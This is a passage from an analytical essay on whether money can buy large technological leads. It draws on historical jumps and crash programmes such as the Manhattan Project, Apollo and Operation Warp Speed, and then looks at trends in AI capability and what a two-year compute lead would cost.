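where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this gives roughly 7,000 knots. A missile that could only just cross the ocean would therefore have been 24 times as fast as the best plane in AI Impacts' record. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts it about 500 years ahead.

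Rockets had been getting faster and flying further for years, so the Atlantic record could jump without rocketry getting ahead of its own trend. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to do 500 years' worth of work to get that lead. Grace argues that someone who watched rockets gain on planes could have forecast the jump, because physics determines how fast a missile must go to reach intercontinental range.

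So a sponsor should be careful about treating these cases as bargains. The cost lay in getting enough range. A sponsor who wanted the missile five years earlier would have had to bring rocket development forward by five years, with all the usual costs of haste, though the lead in speed would then have come at no extra cost.

### Discoveries that money could not order

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and then slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures. A theory published in 1957 explained the effect, and physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

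In 1983 Bednorz and Müller gave up on the usual metal alloys and began looking for superconductors among oxides that contained copper. By 1986 they had a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. A year later another ceramic in the same family, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

Neither sacrifice nor scale explains this jump. Nobody raised the temperature at which the material works by making another property worse, and a larger budget for alloys in 1980 would probably have added only a few degrees, because the useful materials were of a different kind. A sponsor could have helped by paying for searches among materials that accepted theory predicted would fail, but could not have known which searches would succeed. The case supports the view that large, cheap advances are most likely where few people have looked, though it does not show how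 many similar searches found nothing.

Nuclear weapons also followed a discovery in basic physics, but they took an enormous effort as well. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they used the energy in atomic nuclei, which is far greater than the energy in chemical bonds. Careful engineering was necessary to make a bomb work at all, but the size of the lead came from the energy source. Even a bomb a hundred times less powerful would have been over 20 times as powerful as any earlier explosive.

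Grace lists several other features that might explain the jump. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by the time physicists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. These were all present at once, so we can't tell from one case which mattered most.

The jump was also confined to explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak. The lead was enormous for a sponsor who needed to fit as much power as possible into one aircraft, but there may have been no lead for one who wanted cheap explosives.

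In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps came from sudden increases in spending. Another wanted to separate those from technical jumps, because a forecaster can judge directly whether anyone is likely to spend so much. The distinction also helps in estimating the cost of running ahead of a trend. A jump that followed a huge rise in spending is compatible with a structural constraint, since the sponsor may have paid heavily for every year gained, but the superconductors are harder to reconcile with one.

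### Faster progress after a jump

A lead matters more if progress also stays faster afterwards. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. But six of the 20 trends with discontinuities had no such change at the same time. She made these counts at a glance and warns that they need checking before anyone relies on them.

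| Trend | Event near the change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest superconductor | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943 | 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Books produced | Printing press | Doubled in 104 years | Doubled in 43 years |

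Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts calculated leads. It compared each record with the old rate, and generally recognised a new, faster trend only at the third point. If the temperature of superconductors had begun to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41, the first year's progress would have counted as a lead of 13 years, even though there was no jump. The real rise in 1987 was 58 kelvin, ten times as much, so there was both a jump and a faster trend.

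The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards. But no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history, because the new records followed one another so closely.

Changes like these make more sense if each approach, such as wooden hulls, metal alloys or propeller planes, has its own pace than if each field has one fixed pace. A structural constraint that makes one approach very expensive to speed up may not apply to the next. Paying to switch to a faster approach may therefore give a sponsor a lead that keeps growing, while spending the same money on the old approach gives a lead of only a few years.

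After such a switch, even very large advances can be close to trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds that Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 was 23 years ahead of the trend in earlier records. In 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 went more than a thousand times as high but were only about five years ahead, and AI Impacts did not consider that lead robust.

Other jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids, the last four within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The pyramids depended on rulers willing to put vast resources into height, and progress ended when that willingness did. The Great Eastern's record stood for about forty years, whereas the 93-kelvin superconductor held its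 record for about a year.

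## Crash programmes and the years they gained

Governments sometimes pay heavily for crash programmes, which are projects given exceptional resources so that they can reach a goal years sooner than they otherwise would. Estimating how many years a programme gained means guessing when people would have reached the goal without it.

The number of years a crash programme gained can differ greatly from its lead over a trend. The bombs of 1945 were 6,800 years ahead of the trend in explosive power, but physicists already knew about nuclear fission in 1939 and would surely have built a bomb much sooner than that, even without a crash programme.

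### The Manhattan Project

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 because its leaders feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. At its height it employed nearly one American in a thousand, as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

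The hardest part of the Manhattan Project was making enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The project saved time by trying several methods at once, five by Scherer's count. In May 1942 planners expected each method to cost about $100 million, and four went into production. The project also developed two bomb designs, one for uranium and one for plutonium, and the United States dropped one of each on Japan.

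Nobody could have picked the right method in advance. In December 1941 experts considered gaseous diffusion and centrifuges the best ways to separate uranium. Centrifuges proved unworkable, and the project cancelled its plans for a centrifuge plant in November 1942. A government that had backed only centrifuges would have had to start again after eleven months. Gaseous diffusion worked, and together with an electromagnetic method it supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

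Some steps still had to wait for others. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, could not test a plutonium bomb until the reactors at Hanford had made the plutonium. About 80% of the money went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced fissile material, and only 4% to Los Alamos. The project was therefore mostly construction, which a rich sponsor can speed up.

The early estimates were far too low. One put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final bill. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, later told President Roosevelt to expect $400 million. Secrecy kept most of Congress from asking about the overrun, and in early 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding. A sponsor who had to defend every increase in public might have given up, so the final cost is a better guide than the estimates to what such a project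 requires.

Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. We can only guess how much later a bomb would have arrived without the crash programme. Germany isn't a useful comparison because it never started a serious production programme. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it was also rushing to build one and had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

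The number of years gained depends on what the United States would have done otherwise. As a rough calculation, suppose it had started at the same time but tried the methods one after another, and that this halved the cost to $1.1 billion. It would have finished in mid-1947 with a budget of $200 million a year, two years later than it did, or at the end of 1952 with $100 million a year, more than seven years later. A peacetime government might also have started later, or not at all.

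Once the war ended, the project's expensive plants and laboratories declined. According to Wellerstein, the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s.

### Apollo

Congress agreed to pay for a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space. The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Its spending peaked at $3.0 billion in the 1966 budget year, two thirds of NASA's budget. That was 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. But it was 2.2% of federal spending, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project, because the government was much smaller relative to the economy than during the war.

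NASA developed the Saturn V rocket, the main spacecraft and the lunar lander at the same time. None of them depended on a new discovery in physics, and engineers could work on each before the others were finished. A landing needed all three, so finishing one early would not have brought it forward. The rocket took a third of the Apollo programme's money. Astronauts landed in July 1969, three years after spending peaked.

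Compared with the earlier trend in how high people had travelled, the Apollo 8 flight around the Moon in 1968 was about five years early. But the latest points on that trend came from the same space race, so it doesn't show what would have happened without that race. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972. If this means that no government would have paid for a landing without the Cold War, Apollo was more than half a century early.

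That second figure probably overstates what the money achieved, because later governments had less reason to go once Americans had been there. The historical record doesn't narrow the range much, so any single number for the years Apollo gained is a guess.

Spending fell quickly after 1966. NASA made six landings and then stopped. The programme reached its goal early but did not start a faster trend, because the government had paid for a particular achievement and lost interest once NASA delivered it.

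### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. That was roughly 0.06% of the year's GDP, less than a sixth of the share that Apollo or the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

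The programme supported six vaccines, two from each of three platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease. Two of the platforms, including the messenger RNA used by Moderna and by Pfizer and BioNTech, were quick to adapt but had never produced a licensed vaccine. The third was slower but proven. If one platform had failed, the other two might still have worked.

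Companies also overlapped steps that they would normally take in sequence.

| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before trials in people | Some at the same time as trials, or replaced by data from earlier vaccines on the same platform |
| Review between medium and large trials | Six months at one company | Three weeks |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after trials | During trials |
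| First safety and antibody results from a small group | Before large trials | Before large trials |
| Follow-up after the last dose | At least six months for a full licence | Typically two months for emergency authorisation |

The government took on much of the financial risk of manufacturing, since it might have had to throw away every dose of a vaccine that failed. To save time, one company did not look for the smallest effective dose and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

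The stages in the last two rows of the table were much harder to shorten. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart and Moderna's four. With two months of follow-up, the final stage took about three months for each participant. More money couldn't shorten that time, and neither could more volunteers, although they can make a result more certain.

Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genome. A typical vaccine takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). By that comparison, the crash programme gained at least nine years.

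But the ten years include early research that the companies had largely done before 2020, so Warp Speed saved less time than it seemed to. All six told GAO that experience with their platforms had helped with steps normally required for each new vaccine. One could rely on more than ten earlier animal safety studies, and Janssen had used its platform for an Ebola vaccine.

The companies were also in a hurry before the programme existed. The first American trials began by the end of March 2020, about six weeks before the announcement. The programme may have gained only months over what the same companies would have done during a pandemic without federal help, mainly by getting factories ready sooner. This estimate is also guesswork, but it is more relevant than a comparison with an ordinary vaccine for a sponsor who wants to know what the $13 billion bought.

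Vaccine factories could not expand production at will. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original goal. One plant waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Vial-filling plants and experienced managers were also scarce, and the programme asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two sites. The government gave priority to 18 supply contracts, which moved vaccine makers ahead of other buyers but did not by itself produce more supplies.

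After renaming the programme, the government dissolved it and passed its work to the health department, as GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) describes.

### Doubling the budget for medical research

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress raised the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Supporters of the increase wanted more research sooner, rather than a single achievement such as a bomb or a Moon landing. This mainly required trained people.

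*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the results of doubling the NIH's budget. After adjusting for consumer prices, NIH funding rose by 76% in the five years to 2003, compared with 40% in the ten years before. At the earlier rate, a 76% rise would have taken about 17 years, so by 2003 funding was about 12 years ahead of its earlier trend.

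A similar lead is much harder to find in the research. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money, but their share of American scientific articles did not rise. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published.

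None of this proves that the money was wasted. Article counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows what scientists would have published without the increase. Some who missed a grant may have found money elsewhere, which would make grants look less useful than they are. Most of the scientific community believes that the doubling sped up discovery. Still, the 12-year lead in funding produced no visible change in output, as it should have if research rose in proportion to spending.

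A shortage of researchers is one likely reason. Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes many years to train a scientist. In 2005, the average age of people receiving their first standard NIH grant was 43. A five-year programme can't train many new scientists to that level, though it can hire more junior ones. Universities did take on more postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but no permanent post), many of them from abroad.

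When employers compete for a nearly fixed number of people, pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending significantly increased the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautics. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

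If an estimate is 30% to 50% too high, the true effect is between two thirds and about 77% of it, so higher pay would reduce the expected research by roughly a quarter to a third. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) claims that most of the money went into salaries instead of extra research, which is more than these figures support. The article adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same raises.

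Those years ended before the NIH doubling, so Goolsbee's results don't show how much biomedical pay rose. The arrival of foreign postdocs probably held it down. His study also points to a loss that a sponsor's accounts leave out, the research that other employers can no longer afford. When the government bids up the pay of electrical engineers, for example, computer makers have to pay more too, so a crash programme may get ahead partly by setting other projects back.

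### After the doubling

The NIH budget almost stopped growing in 2004, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its value by 6.6%. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a forecast that the fall would reach 13.4% by 2009. On that forecast, the 12-year lead in funding would have shrunk to less than two years.

The table shows what happened to new applications for the NIH's standard research grant.

| Year | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate | Success rate of first versions | Average grant |
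|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $383,000 |

While the NIH's budget was doubling, the average grant grew by 59% and the number of grants by only 30%. In 2006 the NIH awarded just 4% more of these grants than in 1997, although its budget had about doubled since 1998. Because their chances were worse, applicants applied more often. They rewrote and resubmitted rejected proposals, which could delay a project by perhaps a year and left less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals.

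Some of this trouble would have come even if funding had stayed at its peak. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the number of researchers with a simple equation:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)·K_(t−1)

where K is the number of researchers, I is the number of new ones who join in a year, and δ is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits to stay the same size. If it grows to 1,500 in five years by adding 100 a year, it needs 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that it needs only 75 a year. The field is half as large again as before, yet openings for newcomers have fallen by more than half.

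Fast growth is also more disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that building five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number built in a year, adding 100 laboratories over five years causes twice as much as adding them over ten. They recommend raising research spending gradually to a level the country can sustain.

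### Comparing the programmes

The counterfactuals in the last column are guesses, except for the typical time a vaccine takes and the earlier trend in altitude.

| Programme | Work done at the same time | What had to wait | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Four ways to make fissile material, two bomb designs | The plutonium test, until Hanford had made the plutonium | Two to seven, compared with a steady programme on $100 million to $200 million a year |
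| Apollo | Rocket, spacecraft and lander | The landing, until all three worked | Five, compared with the altitude trend; over 50 if nobody else would have gone |
| Warp Speed | Six vaccines, overlapping trials, factories | Early safety results, second doses, two months of follow-up | Nine or more, compared with a typical vaccine; perhaps only months, compared with companies already in a hurry |
| NIH doubling | Thousands of separate projects | The training of senior scientists | No clear gain |

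The three programmes that reached their goals began after most of the basic science had been done. In 1939 the American government set up a small uranium committee, which achieved little. The government committed large sums only after British calculations suggested that a bomb was feasible. Vaccine makers already knew which protein on the virus to target and had methods for teaching the immune system to recognise it. The NIH, by contrast, was paying for much of the basic science itself, and could not say in advance which discoveries it needed.

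The programmes also bought different things. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into industrial plants, and much of Apollo's into rockets and spacecraft. Firms can build those faster if they get enough workers and materials, although a programme that large will also raise engineers' pay. A sponsor whose project depends mainly on a few thousand experts should expect a result closer to the NIH's, unless it can draw those experts away from other work.

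### Programmes that people forget

The American government also tried to speed up energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973. From 1975 to 1980 it spent an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's yearly average. As part of this effort it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that private firms considered too risky. These plants would make substitutes for ordinary oil and gas from materials such as coal.

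The corporation closed in 1986, after oil had become much cheaper. It also lacked the Reagan administration's support and had environmental and administrative problems. By then, getting an expensive fuel years early was of little use to the government. The failure doesn't show that engineers were unable to develop the technology faster, because the fuel also had to compete with oil on price.

The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each served a single government customer and did not need firms or households to adopt anything, according to a 2010 paper by American and British researchers described in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* Energy research also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheaper fuel and a cleaner environment, whereas everyone at NASA understood the goal of landing on the Moon.

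Failures like this are easy to overlook. Wellerstein finds that somebody calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for example to cure cancer or develop solar power. People seldom call for another War on Cancer, the American research campaign that began in the 1970s, because cancer still kills so many people. Doctors can now treat many forms of it, however.

Crash programmes can seem much more likely to succeed than they are if people forget the failures. Suppose governments start 20 programmes and five succeed. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the success rate will seem to be 63% instead of 25%. No one has compiled a full list of crash programmes, so the real rate is unknown.

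A full list of crash programmes would still leave out projects that governments considered and rejected. Officials are more likely to approve a large budget when scientists can already explain how they might reach the goal. A success rate calculated from the full list would therefore be too optimistic for a sponsor whose scientists have no such explanation.

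## Whether AI progress is held to a steady pace

Since 2020, AI companies have multiplied the computing power used to train their largest language models by about five every year. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, also shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would be followed two years later by one that cost $1.2 billion. By comparison, Congress took five years to double the NIH's budget. Yet the models' abilities have improved along fairly straight lines, with a clear bend in 2024 and perhaps another in late 2025.

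The growth in spending may produce those lines. Alternatively, a shortage of people, experiments or willing customers may hold every company to about the same pace, however much it spends.

### The index and the time horizon

A single test seldom lasts long enough to show a trend, because new models soon get nearly everything on it right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many tests into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark, or standard test, follow an S-shaped curve:

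score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. It intends equal differences in score to represent equal improvements, so steady progress is a straight line on ordinary axes. At 14 points a year, a model seven points above the line is six months ahead.

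METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (T/H)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person T hours, H is the horizon and b sets the steepness. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

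The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people timed are skilled but new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

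OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the end of that year, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than 15 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. METR had too few very long tasks to narrow the interval. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

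METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities still improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

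### How sharp the bend is

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the highest score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

METR's time horizon also rises faster in later fits. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. The table adds yearly estimates from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a revised fit from METR (2026), and the fits in METR's results file, which Dror Poleg reports.

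| Models covered | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| 2023 to January 2026, old tasks | 165 days |
| 2023 to January 2026, new tasks | 131 days |
| 2019 to April 2026 | About 188 days |
| 2023 to April 2026 | About 129 days |

When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, close to METR's recent fits. But the two measures are not fully independent, since both draw heavily on coding and other work that a computer can check.

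Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace by comparing eight curves on four measures. Like Farmer and Lafond, Epoch judged the curves by hindcasting, here six months ahead. On three measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combination of mathematics tests), two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

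Several curves that accelerate continuously did well too, so the test can't show whether AI progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests the reason is that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is very little for detecting a change in pace.

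In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR doubts that we can infer much about AI in general from the bend. He thinks a straight line is the right default because people who start with other guesses keep finding that the line predicts better. He offers this as an intuition and admits that his essay provides little direct evidence for it. He also thinks models can be far better at programming than at writing while both abilities improve at about the same rate.

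He has three explanations for the apparent bend:

1. Companies train models on tasks that a program can check cheaply, and evaluators choose tasks for the same reason. The two sets increasingly overlap, so measured progress describes a narrower and narrower part of what people do.
2. Some of METR's hardest tasks favour AI, for instance because a model can check its own score as often as it likes.
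3. With about 20 useful data points, it may partly be luck.

The third explanation has weakened as more models have stayed on the steeper line. The first explanation fits Epoch's results well, since all three measures that accelerated concern coding and mathematics. METR's estimate also depends considerably on the choice of tasks. Changing them shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones.

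Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while horizons were rising from two minutes to 30, but it can't explain the rapid rise since April 2025, when o3's horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

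### Compute, software and a possible speed limit

Growing budgets are the simplest explanation for a straight line. If capability rises by a fixed number of points whenever training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) doubles, steady growth in compute produces steady progress, as in Sahal's identity. Compute doubles every 5.2 months, so if capability rises 14 points a year, each doubling would add about six points.

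But compute had been growing fivefold a year since 2020, and the index rose only six points a year before reasoning models appeared, so something else must have changed in 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates even describes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

Better software is the likely cause. Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability. The newsletter's best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates range even more widely, and much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

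Part of the faster pace could be temporary. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and companies at first devoted little compute to it. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If that share starts at 1%, a company can multiply it by ten twice before it runs out of compute to reassign. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute spending.

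Other people expect a limit outside the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published by Asterisk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that an AI agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from failures that occur only when real organisations use it. Developers have to wait for those failures, and customers may not want to put up with them. More chips would do little to shorten the wait or make customers more tolerant.

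Narayanan also names evidence that would count against his view. If training on games and simulations carried over to messy real work, developers would not have to wait for the outside world. He would also be impressed by an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

His limit applies to useful real-world work, but perhaps not to benchmark scores. A company could get two years ahead on coding tests and still wait as long as everyone else for hospitals to trust its models. The limit would most constrain work whose success is hardest to check, which is also where METR's latest tests found the models weakest.

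Large increases in effort at AI companies have so far produced no enormous leap. Greenblatt had seen a plausible case for METR horizons of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing much larger training runs. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jump. By contrast, Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already a little above the trend, and decided within two months that this was much too low. Horizons can evidently get several months ahead of a forecast, although the measurements that persuaded her were very noisy.

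### How long anyone stays in front

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year. No laboratory should have been able to get far ahead if some limit held them all to the same pace. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top position has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

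By a rough comparison, leads have shrunk to about a seventh of their former length in time, but only to about a third of their former size in capability. When progress ran at six points a year, a one-year lead equalled six points. At 14 points a year, a seven-week lead equals 1.9 points.

Short leads are consistent with a common speed limit, but they would also occur without one. Suppose five companies each release a new model every eight months, with the releases evenly spaced, and each model is slightly better than all earlier ones. The lead would change about every seven weeks, whether the companies were going as fast as they could or just fast enough to beat one another, as hard-disk makers once did. Rivals could also stay close because they copy one another, hire one another's staff and have similar budgets.

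GPT-4's year in the lead is stronger evidence, because it shows that one company could be well ahead when few others were trying as hard. A company might not be able to do the same now, because the field is more crowded and a rival two years behind on compute has a strong reason to catch up.

Some groups have stayed behind for longer. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps between four and 14 months. Training compute usually grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. American restrictions on chip exports may explain some of the gap. If so, a lasting difference in resources can keep one group of companies months ahead of another, though the American lead has not reached several years.

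Public releases also don't show all of a company's progress. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company could therefore be further ahead than the index shows.

### The price of a two-year lead

If the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a sponsor who wants to be two years ahead on compute needs 25 times as much as the leading company uses at the same date.

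Only part of the sponsor's cost comes from running ahead of the trend. Companies that follow the trend will also use 25 times today's compute in two years, but they will pay only about 12 times today's cost because chips keep getting cheaper. The sponsor pays today's prices, so the same calculations cost it about twice as much.

Two years of compute growth are worth less than two years of progress, however, because software improves too. If software makes compute s times as effective each year, the lead in years from 25 times the compute is

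ln 25 / ln(5s)

| Yearly gain from software | Lead from 25 times the compute | Compute needed for a two-year lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 25 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 years | 100 times |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 2,500 times |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 62,500 times |

The newsletter's best guess is a tenfold gain, which would put a project with 25 times the compute but ordinary software about ten months ahead. Sponsors facing the figures in the lower half of the last column have no hope of meeting them and would do better to look for software that others lack.

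The table may be too pessimistic, because it treats software and compute as separate. The newsletter describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient when it used 3 × 10^16. If many improvements help more at larger scale, a project with far more compute would get some of the coming years' software gains early.

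A national project would have trouble buying even the first 25-fold increase. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the leading company trained its models on that much capacity, a 25-fold increase would require the equivalent of 37.5 million H100s. Meta expects its largest data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

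Apollo's peak share of American GDP, 0.4%, would now be roughly $120 billion a year. If capacity equal to one H100 costs $20,000, including its share of the building and equipment, a year's spending at that level would buy the equivalent of six million H100s, or four times the capacity of the largest data centre. That is a lead of ten months on compute alone, but only about four months in capability if software adds a tenfold gain each year. Buying all 37.5 million would cost $750 billion, or more than six years' spending at the Apollo level.

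Supplying the electricity would be as difficult. The largest data centres each use nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Twenty-five times that would match the demand of about 25 million homes, though more efficient chips would reduce the power needed and the project could spread the load over many sites.

Epoch estimates that developers need about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre. If the trend continues, leading companies will use 25 times as much compute by the time it opens as they do now. To be two years ahead of the trend when it opens, the data centre would need 625 times as much compute as the leader uses now.

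A government could move sooner by taking over chips that already exist. If it merged five companies with equal compute, the combined project would have five times as much as any one of them, which amounts to a lead of one year in compute or about five months in capability. The companies would have to stop serving customers and running their own experiments to free all those chips. A project with 25 times the compute of the leading company's training might need more AI chips than exist in the world, and it would if that training already uses more than 4% of them.

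The project could also run the chips for longer. Five times the chips for five times as long gives 25 times the calculations, but a three-month run then takes 15 months, and the extra year uses up half of the lead.

### If compute grows more slowly

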